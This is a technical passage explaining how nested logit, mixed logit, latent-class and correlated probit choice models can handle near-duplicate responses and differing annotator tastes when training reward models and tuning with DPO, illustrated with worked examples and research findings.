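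Suppose "dog", "cat" and "feline" all have a score of 0, and the two cat words share a nest. The nest's inclusive value is then ln 2, so "dog" is chosen with probability 1/(1 + 2^λ).

| λ | Correlation of "cat" and "feline" | P("dog") | P("cat") | Odds of "dog" to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.41 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 1.87 to 1 |
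| tends to 0 | tends to 1 | tends to 0.50 | tends to 0.25 | tends to 2 to 1 |

Together, *n* responses with equal scores in one nest count as *n*^λ separate responses. Under the ordinary logit, a rater choosing among ten paraphrases and one rival answer with the same score picks a paraphrase 91 per cent of the time. Putting the paraphrases in one nest lowers this to 76 per cent when λ is 0.5 and 56 per cent when λ is 0.1.

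### The generalized extreme value family

Moshe Ben-Akiva introduced nested logit in 1973 to model travel demand, and Williams developed it in 1977 in work on how to value the benefits of transport. In 1978 McFadden, who was studying how people choose where to live, showed that it belongs to a larger family, the generalized extreme value models. Each model in the family comes from a function *F* of the exponentiated scores *v*(*y*) = exp *r*(*y*), and the probability of choosing *y* is

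*v*(*y*) × (slope of *F* with respect to *v*(*y*)) / *F*.

If *F* is the plain sum of the exponentiated scores, every slope is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary logit. For nested logit, *F* raises each exponentiated score to the power 1/λ, adds up the results within each nest, raises each total to the power λ, and adds up the nests. McFadden's conditions on *F* guarantee that some set of possibly correlated Gumbel utilities produces the probabilities. One condition is that doubling every exponentiated score doubles *F*.

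Nested logit meets these conditions for any scores as long as λ is above 0 and no greater than 1. The formulas still give probabilities when λ is larger, but these can violate regularity, which every random utility model obeys. Suppose people prefer "dog" to "cat" by 4 to 1 and λ is 2. Adding "feline" with the same score as "cat" then raises the probability of "cat" from 20 to 25 per cent. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, note that economists have reported values above 1, for example in a study of product bundles, where items can make each other more attractive. Paraphrases have no obvious way of making each other more attractive, so a developer who got such an estimate should first suspect that the responses were grouped wrongly.

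### Which odds stay fixed

IIA holds for two responses in the same nest, so the odds of "cat" to "feline" are the same in every choice set that contains both. The odds between responses in different nests also stay the same if the added response belongs to a third nest, so adding "hamster" would lower the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" by the same proportion. These odds change only if the added response shares a nest with one of the two, as "feline" does with "cat". Economists call this change the similarity effect.

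Textbooks often describe nested logit by these rules alone. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that the rules also fit a broader class of models, in which the appeal of a nest can depend on its members in any way. Data could easily refute even this broader class, which requires that among any three responses, at least one pair has the same odds alone as in the triple. This follows because either two of the three share a nest or all three are in different nests. A developer with repeated choices could check this before deciding on any nests.

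### Undoing the reversal

In the population where 60 per cent of annotators like *y*₁ and *y*₂ equally and 40 per cent prefer *y*₃, the ordinary logit fitted to triples scored *y*₃ highest. Now put *y*₁ and *y*₂ in one nest, and let *d* be the amount by which their common score exceeds that of *y*₃. The nest must win 60 per cent of the time, so *d* + λ ln 2 = ln 1.5, or

*d* = 0.41 − 0.69λ.

When λ is 1, *d* is −0.29, which is the reversed reward. As λ falls to 0, *d* rises to 0.41, the value that matches people's pairwise preferences. The order is right when λ is below about 0.58.

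The triples don't determine λ, because every value reproduces the shares of 30, 30 and 40 per cent exactly. Pairwise comparisons of *y*₁ with *y*₃ put *d* at 0.41, so λ must be about 0. To estimate λ reliably, developers therefore need choice sets in which the number of near-duplicates varies.

Each training set in Xu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lacked that variation. If the three GPT-4 answers in each set of four were interchangeable, a nested logit would have scored GPT-4's answers higher than GPT-3.5's only with λ below 0.77, and those choices would have provided no evidence for such a value. Fitting the model to the pairs and the sets of four together would have pushed λ towards 0, since GPT-4 won about 70 per cent of the time in both.

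Rankings need more care. Repeating the nested logit formula after each pick, as Plackett-Luce does with the ordinary one, gives wrong answers. Once a majority annotator has put *y*₁ first, the repeated formula predicts that *y*₂ beats *y*₃ 60 per cent of the time, whereas in this population it always does. For three responses, the correct calculation for any random utility model is

P(*y*₁, then *y*₂, then *y*₃) = P(*y*₂ chosen from *y*₂ and *y*₃) − P(*y*₂ chosen from all three).

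As λ tends to 0, this gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is the true share. Longer rankings need more terms, and developers may prefer to break them into pairs.

### A stretched scale for similar pairs

Nested logit differs from Bradley-Terry in a pair only when both responses come from the same nest:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))/λ)).

When two responses are in the same nest, their shared noise cancels, so less noise obscures the difference in their scores. A score gap of 0.41 produces a 60 per cent preference for the higher-scoring response when the two are in different nests. When they are in the same nest, the preference is 69 per cent with λ at 0.5 and 88 per cent with λ at 0.2.

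The stretched scale resolves the contradiction in the typing error example, where A and B were equally popular and Bradley-Terry gave the corrected copy of B the same 95 per cent preference over A as over B. If B and its corrected copy share a nest with λ at 0.1, a 95 per cent preference between them implies a score gap of only 0.1 × ln 19, or 0.29. The copy is then predicted to be preferred to A 57 per cent of the time, which is plausible. The two models differ more in tuning. With β at 0.1, the smaller gap multiplies the odds of writing the corrected copy instead of A by 19, compared with about 6 trillion under Bradley-Terry.

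Pairs like these can also reveal λ, because the same gap appears on both scales. This is consistent with the proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify correlated normal utilities, because their model has to learn which responses are correlated, while here the developer has already specified the nests. The two near-duplicates must differ in score, because any λ fits when annotators split evenly between them.

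Psychologists studied similarity in pairwise choice before economists had nested logit. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, credit Amos Tversky and Edward Russo with a 1969 proof that independence from irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. This requires that if at least half of people prefer *a* to *b* and at least half prefer *b* to *c*, the share who prefer *a* to *c* is at least as large as the larger of those two shares. This independence condition concerns pairs and is weaker than Luce's. It implies that two responses that do equally well against one opponent do equally well against every opponent.

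Similar responses violate even this weaker condition. In the example with λ = 0.1, A and B do equally well against any unrelated response, but A beats the corrected copy of B 43 per cent of the time, while B beats it only 5 per cent of the time.

More recent experiments provide similar evidence. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, propose that, for a given difference in value, options are easier to compare when they share more features. Their measures of complexity predicted errors and inconsistency in experimental binary choices. They attribute this to the difficulty of the comparison rather than to shared tastes, but the prediction for similar pairs is the same. The options were goods with several attributes, lotteries and payments at different dates, so the size of the effect for text is unknown.

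Nested logit doesn't fix every failure in pairwise data. In the earlier example, most annotators preferred A to both B and C, but extra copies of C put B ahead of A. Putting the copies in one nest doesn't change this result, because the comparisons that matter are between nests, and those still follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Weighting the comparisons by similarity addresses that problem, and a developer could combine it with nested logit.

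### How to form nests for text

Commuters choose among the same few modes of transport every day, so a researcher can define the nests once. Each prompt to a language model has different responses, so the developer needs a rule that can sort the responses to any prompt into nests. The developer would probably also have to use one λ for all nests, since no nest has enough data to estimate its own.

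For mathematics and factual questions, a simple rule is to group responses by their final answer, so two solutions that both arrive at 12 go into one nest. But this rule would fail on Xu and colleagues' question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The short and detailed answers all say no, so they would share one nest. Within a single nest, nested logit is an ordinary logit with rescaled scores, so the reward would be reversed as before.

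Grouping by source model would have worked there, because GPT-4 wrote the detailed answers and GPT-3.5 wrote the short ones. In other cases, this grouping could put near-duplicates in separate groups, such as the identical mottos from two Qwen models, and treat them as independent options.

Clustering text embeddings works for any response, but someone has to choose how close two responses must be to share a group. A loose threshold groups different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, while a strict one separates paraphrases. The choice is harder for open-ended writing, because two poems may share a theme and nothing else.

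A nested logit with the wrong nests can predict preferences less accurately than an ordinary logit. If the developer puts *y*₂ and *y*₃ in one nest, leaves *y*₁ on its own, and fixes λ at 0.5, the model fitted to triples from the 60 to 40 population predicts that 64 per cent of people prefer *y*₃ to *y*₁. The true share is 40 per cent, and the ordinary logit predicted 57 per cent. The model with the wrong nests also predicts that 60 per cent prefer *y*₂ to *y*₁, although annotators like them equally.

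A simpler alternative is to treat each group as a single option and ignore which member the annotator chose. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes this safe. One is that every chooser ranks the members of a group next to one another, as with clones in voting theory. The other is that the group's make-up does not vary with the other options on offer. When both fail, the estimated scores can put two options in the wrong order, as happened in some of the paper's simulations. Merging therefore suits true paraphrases better than broad groups such as "detailed answers", in which some members are much better than others.

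### Learning the nests from choices

Choice data can help identify the nests. Kovach and Tserenjigmid classify two options as similar if their relative odds stay the same in every choice set, regardless of the options' features. Each possible grouping implies that certain odds, both within and between nests, are fixed, and their method picks the grouping with the smallest departures from those fixed odds in the data. Seven options can be grouped in 877 ways, but a shortcut reduces the number of candidates to at most the number of options. In 2,400 simulated trials with six options in two nests, the method found the true nests every time when the errors in the choice frequencies were small, and more than 97 per cent of the time when they were larger.

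An earlier method, by Benson and colleagues, first tests IIA and then fits the scores. Aboutaleb and colleagues object to this order because the noise is whatever the scores leave out, so two options may have correlated noise under one set of scores and independent noise under another. For example, two long responses may look correlated only because the reward model ignores length. Aboutaleb and colleagues choose the nests and the scores together, by integer programming. Their method also allows nests within nests, where λ is no larger in an inner nest than in the one around it. For text, the levels might be topic, idea and wording. The method recovered the true structure from simulated choices, and they also applied it to a survey of travel in Massachusetts.

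Neither method transfers directly to preference data. Kovach and Tserenjigmid's method requires the same options to appear in several choice sets, and Aboutaleb and colleagues' method learns one structure for a fixed list of alternatives. A developer could apply them to kinds of response that recur across prompts, such as short and detailed answers. A developer could also learn the rule that sorts responses into groups, by choosing the embedding threshold that best predicts choices on prompts held out from training.

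A response can also resemble one rival in content and another in tone. Cross-nested logit allows for this by dividing each response among several nests, with weights that add up to 1. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that, with no restrictions on the nests, weights or λ, the model can reproduce any choice probabilities above zero, so a good fit would not show which responses are similar. For text, the developer would have to fix the weights in advance or derive them from a simple rule with few parameters.

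### Fitting the model

For a recorded choice of *y* from nest *G*, the training loss is

−ln P(*y* | *S*) = −*r*(*y*)/λ + (1 − λ)I(*G*) + ln Σ exp(λI(*H*)).

The usual gradient methods can minimise this loss for a neural reward model, with λ as one more parameter. The loss should also work with DPO. Adding a constant to every score raises each λI(*H*) by the same constant, so the unknown term β ln Z cancels as it does in the ordinary logit.

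A nested logit is harder to fit than an ordinary logit, even with simple scores. If the scores are weighted sums of known attributes and λ is fixed, the log-likelihood is concave, so any peak is the highest one. This no longer holds when the researcher also estimates λ, because λ divides the scores and multiplies the inclusive values. An older shortcut fits the choices within nests first, then uses their inclusive values to fit the choice of nest. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* describes this as consistent but less efficient than estimating all the parameters together.

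Pham and Mai (2026), in *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models*, offer the first method with a guarantee for the joint problem. It divides the possible values of λ into regions, calculates an upper limit on the likelihood in each, and discards regions that cannot beat the best fit so far. They tested it on 30 random samples from each of eight datasets about travel, fishing, heating, yogurt and crackers. In all 240 cases, the method came within 1 per cent of the best possible log-likelihood. Standard solvers sometimes stopped early without warning. In the worst case, the best of five attempts by each of three solvers was 4.3 per cent short.

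Nested logit also predicted new choices better. Pham and Mai selected the nests using only the training data, then compared the two models on held-out choices in 160 of the samples. Nested logit had the higher log-likelihood in 154, with an average improvement of 8.2 per cent. This was almost the same as on the training data, so the extra parameters were capturing real patterns of substitution.

These datasets have only three to five options each, and 76 of the 111 groupings that Pham and Mai tried gave the same fit as an ordinary logit. This offers some protection against bad nests, provided the developer estimates λ instead of fixing it. The groupings that did help were not always intuitive. For Canadian travellers, the selected grouping put planes, buses and cars together and left the train on its own.

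The guarantee would cover a linear reward on fixed text embeddings but not a neural reward model, whose loss has many local minima even when λ is fixed. Sharing one λ across all nests would keep the search small. In Pham and Mai's simulations, going from two nests to three, each with its own λ, multiplied the number of regions to search by about 13, and going from three to four multiplied it by another 17. With a single λ, a developer could fit the model at 20 values between 0 and 1 and keep the best.

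A fair test would compare the resulting rewards on real annotators' choices. Gerrits and Akkerman (2026), in *Why Customer Choice Models Matter*, warn that evaluating a pricing policy for grocery deliveries with the same choice model that produced it can make the policy look better than it is. Testing a nested reward on simulated annotators who follow a nested logit would have the same problem.

Nested logit may not be the best alternative to the ordinary logit. In *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*, Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues (2023) modelled how families in San Francisco ranked kindergarten programmes. A model in which each family's earlier picks changed the appeal of the remaining schools did considerably better than nested logit. Nested logit also draws new shared noise for every choice, so under this model an annotator who picks the detailed answer to one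 prompt is no more likely to pick the detailed answer to the next.

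## Mixed logit and correlated probit: modelling different annotators

An annotator who prefers detailed answers will probably prefer them on the next prompt too. Mixed logit allows for this by giving each annotator their own scores, which carry over from one choice to the next. Correlated probit instead describes the averages and correlations of utilities across the population. A developer can use either model to account for near-duplicates without first sorting responses into nests.

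### One logit for each taste

Write *r*(*y*; *a*) for the score that an annotator with taste *a* gives to response *y*. Under mixed logit, each annotator chooses by the ordinary logit formula, and the population's choice probabilities are an average over tastes:

P(*y* | *S*) = ∫ [exp *r*(*y*; *a*) / Σ exp *r*(*y*′; *a*)] d*G*(*a*),

where *G* is the distribution of tastes and the sum covers every response in *S*. If there are only a few types of annotator, the integral becomes a sum weighted by each type's share of the population. Economists call this version a latent class model.

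Suppose half the annotators add *s* to the score of "dog", the other half add *s* to the scores of both "cat" and "feline", and all other scores are zero. In the first group the odds of "dog" to "cat" are *e*ˢ to 1 whatever else is on offer, and in the second they are 1 to *e*ˢ. IIA therefore holds for every annotator. With all three words shown, the share of the whole population that chooses "dog" is

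½ × *e*ˢ/(*e*ˢ + 2) + ½ × 1/(1 + 2*e*ˢ).

| *s* | Dog lovers choosing "dog" | Cat lovers choosing "dog" | Everyone | Odds of "dog" to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 1.48 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.003 | 0.495 | 1.96 to 1 |

When only "dog" and "cat" are shown, "dog" gets half of the choices for every *s*. IIA fails for the population whenever *s* is not zero, because the groups' probabilities have different denominators, which no longer cancel.

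Xu and colleagues call this a soft choice model and list it among the models that satisfy IIA. That is correct for a single type of annotator but generally false when there are several. As *s* grows, the pet example approaches the two-type model they use to show how IIA fails.

Mixed logit can also stop extra copies of C from putting B ahead of A, which nested logit could not do. If each type of annotator has its own scores and chooses by the logit formula, copies of C do not affect that type's scores for A and B. The developer then has several sets of scores and must decide how to combine them.

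### What mixed logit can approximate

McFadden and Train (2000) prove in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired. They approximate the true utility by a polynomial in the options' attributes, with coefficients that vary between people. They then add independent Gumbel noise to each option, which turns each person's choices into a logit. If the noise is small enough, it rarely changes what anyone chooses.

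The conditions rule out ties and options whose attributes become indistinguishable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a cat lover who is exactly indifferent between "cat" and "feline", though the pet example reaches that case in the limit.

McFadden and Train note that their theorem does not show how many attributes or types a good approximation needs, but they cite simulations in which a few types captured quite complex patterns. Estimates can also grow without limit. For example, if exactly half the population chooses "dog" from all three words, raising *s* always improves the fit. McFadden and Train consider this rare in practice because no real model is exact, and a penalty on large scores would prevent it.

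The theorem also relies on being able to add terms to the polynomial. Applied researchers often use a short list of features and let only their weights vary. According to *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023), such models can't reproduce all random utility behaviour unless there are few options relative to the number of features. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) gives the exact condition for a fixed set of options, which in general is that the number of features must be at least the number of options minus one.

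For example, suppose a short, a medium and a long response differ only in length. If some annotators always rank the medium response first and others always rank it last, no distribution of weights on length can reproduce their choices. Adding squared length as a second feature solves the problem. In the paper's application to DVD sales data, with four options and two features, linear mixed logits could not closely approximate half of the possible rankings.

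A text embedding with 1,500 dimensions easily meets the condition for the handful of responses in a typical choice set. A reward built from three ratings, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, would meet it for at most four responses.

### Fitting by simulation

The integral over tastes rarely has a closed form, so researchers estimate it by simulation. They draw a few hundred tastes from a trial version of *G*, compute the logit probability of the recorded choice under each, and average the results. They then adjust *G* to make the recorded choices more probable, reusing the same random draws at each step so that the estimated likelihood changes only because *G* does.

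The simulated probability is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. McFadden and Train show that this bias becomes negligible if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the number of records, and advise using considerably more. The method of simulated moments instead avoids the logarithm by comparing actual choices directly with simulated probabilities, so the number of draws need not grow with the data.

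In their application, 4,654 people each chose among six vehicles that ran on different fuels. A mixed logit estimated with 250 draws per person fitted significantly better than an ordinary logit. Even with that many draws, the usual formula understated the standard errors by 10 to 20 per cent.

McFadden and Train also offer a test for whether tastes vary that requires only an ordinary logit. For each feature *x*, the researcher calculates

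*z* = ½(*x* − *x̄*)²,

where *x̄* is the feature's average over the choice set, weighted by the predicted choice probabilities. The researcher then adds *z* to the logit as an extra feature and tests whether its coefficient is zero. When tastes vary, unusual options get more choices than the logit predicts, because some people like them very much.

With 1,000 simulated choices among three options, the test detected varying tastes 40 per cent of the time when half the people cared about one attribute and the other half about another. In a different design, it detected them only 8 per cent of the time, at a nominal 5 per cent level. In an evenly matched pair, both responses are equally far from the average, so *z* is the same for both and the pair contributes nothing to the test.

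### Learning types from repeated choices

Researchers usually fit a latent class model with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses each type's current scores to calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to that type, given the annotator's choices. The maximization step refits each type's scores, weighting every record by those probabilities, and updates the types' shares of the population. No round can lower the likelihood, but EM may settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess.

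With the two equal groups and *s* = 2, an annotator who picks "dog" over "cat" is a dog lover with probability 0.88. Each further such choice on a comparable prompt multiplies the odds by *e*², or about 7.4, so after three choices the odds are about 400 to 1. If the annotator instead picks "dog" twice and "cat" once, the probability is again 0.88.

With several choices from each annotator, the mixed logit probability of the whole sequence is

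P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₜ) = ∫ P(*y*₁ | *S*₁; *a*) × … × P(*y*ₜ | *S*ₜ; *a*) d*G*(*a*).

The product is inside the integral because one person with one taste made all the choices. Several choices by the same annotator can reveal types that can't be detected from single choices. In the 60 to 40 population, an ordinary logit fits the choices from one triple exactly, so there is no reason to add a second type. But if tastes carry over between prompts, 40 per cent of annotators will choose the minority's kind of answer on both of two prompts, while an ordinary logit predicts 16 per cent. To detect this difference, the developer must know which choices came from the same annotator.

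### Why one pair per annotator is not enough

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one pairwise choice from each annotator cannot reveal the distribution of tastes, however many annotators there are. The paper assumes that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose half the population has weights *b* and the other half has the opposite weights, −*b*. If the first half prefers one response to another with probability *p*, the second half prefers it with probability 1 − *p*, so the average is ½ whatever *b* is.

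The dog and cat lovers are such a population. Every pair of the three words splits evenly whatever the value of *s*, so pairwise data can't distinguish people who barely care from two groups with strong and opposite tastes. When people choose among all three words, the share of "dog" rises from a third towards a half as *s* grows, so these choices can be used to estimate *s*.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines another possibility, that when forced choices split evenly, some annotators would have declared a tie if allowed.

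Pairwise comparisons still contain some evidence that annotators' tastes vary, such as the violation of the product rule in the example with A, B and C. Only the variation that cancels out cannot be detected from them.

A 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues guarantees that only one distribution of tastes fits the choice probabilities for choice sets of at least three responses. It requires that rewards be linear, that extreme tastes not be too common, that tastes be independent of which responses an annotator sees, and that features vary freely in a region around zero. The last condition implies that some choice sets contain responses with almost identical features. People choose among those almost at random, so learning much from them could take an enormous number of choices. The theorem assumes that the choice probabilities are known exactly and does not establish how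 many records a developer needs.

Developers can instead collect many pairs from each annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this identifies a person's weights if the comparisons are varied enough, but it requires at least as many comparisons as features. This is impractical with a 1,500-dimensional embedding, because each annotator would have to make at least 1,500 comparisons.

Learning a few types of annotator is much easier than learning every individual's preferences. In the pet example, two choices per person are enough in principle to estimate *s*, because the share of annotators who pick "dog" on both of two comparable prompts rises from a quarter when *s* is 0 towards a half as *s* grows. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also finds that even minimal information about annotators, such as which two labels came from the same person, can improve tuning.

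### Tuning a language model for each type

Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with DPO in a method called EM-DPO. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each assumed type of annotator. The expectation step uses each copy's DPO scores to calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. The maximization step then tunes each copy by DPO, weighting each annotator's records by the probability that the annotator belongs to that copy's type. The method accepts choices among two or more responses.

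One experiment tested the argument about pairs directly by simulating people with three personalities, who chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each person made one choice. The first two personalities each made up 30 per cent of the population and had exactly opposite tastes. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the tuned models favoured the phrase that each personality preferred. The last column averages these figures, weighted by each personality's share of the population.

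| Method | First type | Opposite type | Third type | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 | 58.0 |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| One DPO model per type, types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |

EM-DPO with pairs did no better overall than a single model, as the theory suggests. Using choices from three responses helped the two opposed types, but recovered only a small part of the improvement that knowing the types would have given. Some of that gain may not come from identification, because a choice from three contains more information than a choice from two. The researchers also evaluated each type on the tuned model that suited it best, which favours methods that produce several models.

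A second experiment used survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 pairwise choices from each of 1,500 simulated people. EM-DPO separated chosen from rejected answers by wider margins than a single DPO model did, but was no more accurate in two of the four countries. Its accuracy averaged 73.5 per cent, compared with 73.0 for the single model. Its margins were also wider than those of models trained with the countries known, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a sign that EM found differences within countries. But a wider margin without higher accuracy may only mean that the model is more confident.

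### Types within one language model

A language model used as an annotator can also behave like a group of people who disagree. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair several times, with four prompt wordings and both presentation orders.

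The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity in nearly every case by more than sampling error could explain, and still did so when the wording and order were held fixed. This rules out a single set of scores with independent, identically distributed noise. (Chawla and colleagues attribute the property to all random utility models, but they use that term only for models with such noise.)

They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each allowing for some random choices. When they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted the choices on those pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. The largest gains were on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

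Human choices on the same dilemmas gave an effective number of 2.6 components. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, represented choices that protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, represented choices that protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled that of the largest component.

Not every component represents a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's ranking of the 50 cities by population put Denver third in two components and forty-first in the largest component. This looks like inconsistent knowledge rather than a difference of opinion.

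The number of components is also uncertain. On simulated data, the fitting procedure worked well with up to four components but less well with five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a mixture from a single ordering with correlated noise. They also used only pairs, where an equal mixture of two opposite orderings produces the same even splits as choosing at random.

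In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study choices between hotel rooms. They argue against using mixed logit for a single language model because its answers vary through sampling noise, whereas mixed logit is meant for people with stable differences. This is a good reason not to treat the mixture's components as separate decision-makers, but a weaker reason to use an ordinary logit, because Thurstone's original model already described one person whose impressions vary. If a mixture predicts an AI judge's choices better than an ordinary logit does, developers who use that judge should expect IIA to fail even with only one annotator.

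### Correlated probit

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues model the utilities of *n* responses with a joint normal distribution instead of types. The distribution has a mean for each response and a covariance for each pair. If the utilities of "cat" and "feline" are highly correlated, people who like one usually like the other. The model can also use a person's past choices to predict their next one, whereas an ordinary logit gives everyone the same prediction.

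For a pair of responses the model gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √V),

where μ is a response's average utility, V is the variance of the difference between the two utilities, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is ½ whatever the covariances are. Pairs are also too few when the averages differ. After allowing for changes that never affect choices, such as adding the same amount to every utility, ten responses leave 53 free parameters but only 45 pairwise probabilities. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for three or more responses, infinitely many versions of the model fit any set of pairwise probabilities the model can produce.

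Larger choice sets reveal the correlations. Suppose the three pet words have equal averages and variances, "cat" and "feline" have correlation ρ, and "dog" is independent of both. When all three are shown, the probability of "dog" is

¼ + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π.

This gives 33 per cent when ρ is 0, 45 per cent when it is 0.9 and 50 per cent when it is 1.

The general proof starts with three responses and the probabilities of their six possible rankings, which can be calculated from best-of-three and pairwise choices. Only differences in utility matter, so each annotator can be represented as a point in a plane, which three lines divide into six wedges, one for each ranking. The proof rescales the plane so that the annotators form a round cloud. The pairwise probabilities then determine how far the centre of the cloud is from each line, and the shares of annotators in the wedges determine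 the angles between the lines. The distances and angles together determine the averages and covariances, up to an overall scale. With more than three responses, the variance of a pair's utility difference must be the same in any two triples that share the pair, which puts all triples on one scale.

To estimate every average and covariance to within ε, their method needs on the order of *n*²/ε² rankings of three responses, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove this is close to the best possible, because every pair must appear in about 1/ε² choice sets and a triple contains only three pairs. With 100 responses and ε = 0.1, *n*²/ε² is a million.

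The guarantee is much weaker for near-duplicates. It contains a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking in any triple. If "cat" and "feline" have a correlation of 0.9, few people rank "dog" between them, so γ is about 0.05 and the factor is about 10³¹. Real performance may be far better, but this worst-case bound gives a developer no practical assurance.

Preference data also contain too many responses for a developer to estimate a separate covariance for each pair. A developer could instead calculate the covariances from the responses' embeddings. If annotators' weights on the embedding features follow a normal distribution, utilities are correlated, and similar responses have similar utilities. Adding independent Gumbel noise to those utilities gives a mixed logit, so correlated probit and mixed logit are closely related.

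### Results on sushi, jokes and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested, first on simulated people, whether their model could predict someone's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When all options had the same average utility and every covariance was plus or minus one, the probit trained on choices among three options was right 79 per cent of the time. The logit was right 50 per cent of the time, as it must be when all options are equally popular, and so was a probit trained on pairs. With random covariances, the three-way probit was right 67 per cent of the time and the logit 50 per cent. When utilities were uncorrelated, the three-way probit had no advantage.

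On real data about preferences for sushi, jokes and films, the probit improved on the logit much less. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the two models had the same median accuracy to the nearest percentage point. In the other two, the probit scored 68 per cent against the logit's 66 on a sushi dataset, and one point below the logit on a film dataset. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that the items in these datasets differ strongly in average popularity, so the logit already predicts well. The three-way probit beat the pairwise probit in almost every comparison, by up to five points.

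The learned correlations were still sensible. The utilities of *Spider-Man* and its first sequel had a correlation of 0.56, while those of *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* had a correlation of −0.41.

None of the data were choices between language model responses. The tests also covered only choices between two options, so they do not show whether the model predicts what happens when a near-duplicate is added to the choice set, which is where the logit should do worst.

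### What each model costs

| Model | What the developer adds to the logit | How to calculate a choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | A rule for grouping responses, and λ | Closed formula |
| Latent classes | A set of scores for each type, and the types' shares | One logit formula per type |
| Mixed logit with continuous tastes | A distribution of weights on features | Average over hundreds of draws |
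| Correlated probit | A covariance for each pair, or a rule based on features | Simulation or numerical integration |

The extra calculation may be manageable for a reward model. Most of the computation goes into running a large network, which is needed only once per response. Different annotator types can share the network and have separate final layers, and simulated tastes can reuse the same embedding. EM-DPO in its basic form needs much more computation and storage, because it tunes and stores a whole language model for each type.

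Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow (2025) show in *RUM-NN* that simulation can work inside a neural network. Their network calculates a score for each option, adds random noise with learned correlations, and averages the resulting choices over many draws. With independent Gumbel noise it matched an ordinary logit, and with fewer restrictions it did better on two travel datasets from Switzerland and London. McFadden and Train cite studies in which approximating a probit with a mixed logit was as fast and accurate as simulating the probit directly.

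Data will probably be the larger expense. Developers need choice sets of three or more responses, or several choices from each identifiable annotator, and reading a third response takes time. Halpern and colleagues list recent work on response times as another source of information about strength of preference. Annotation software could record these times without asking extra questions.

### What to maximise when tastes differ

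With several rewards instead of one, tuning no longer has an obvious target, so the developer must choose one. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer answer A to answer B by 2 points of reward, and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 4 points. If users choose between the two answers by the logit formula, 54 per cent pick A.

A reward model fitted to these choices ranks A first, and a maximal lottery would always choose A, even though B's average reward is 0.4 points higher. In pairwise data, a strong preference has only slightly more influence than a moderate one, because widening the reward gap from 2 to 4 points raises the probability of choosing the favourite only from 88 to 98 per cent. *The Sign Estimator* also criticises standard training for giving strong preferences too little influence and weak ones too much.

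Another option is to minimise the regret of the worst-off type, where regret is the reward a type loses by not getting its own best model. Ignoring the KL penalty, a model that writes A a third of the time gives both types a regret of 4/3. Always writing A would give the minority a regret of 4, and always writing B would give the majority a regret of 2. Chidambaram and colleagues use this criterion to combine their models into one. On the survey data, it reduced the largest regret of any inferred type to 1.73, versus 3.18 with ordinary DPO.

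*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues for the average reward if everyone must share one model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call satisfying users on average a minimal requirement. But averaging requires comparing the size of different people's rewards, and mixed logit does this by assuming that everyone has the same amount of Gumbel noise. An annotator who chooses carefully therefore appears to have stronger preferences than one who cares just as much but often misreads the responses, and so gets more weight in the average. Minimising the largest regret has the same weakness.

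Developers can avoid part of this problem by giving different users different answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes EM-based tuning as a step towards models for particular types of user. A new user's first few choices could indicate which model to use, if the types found in the training data also exist among users.

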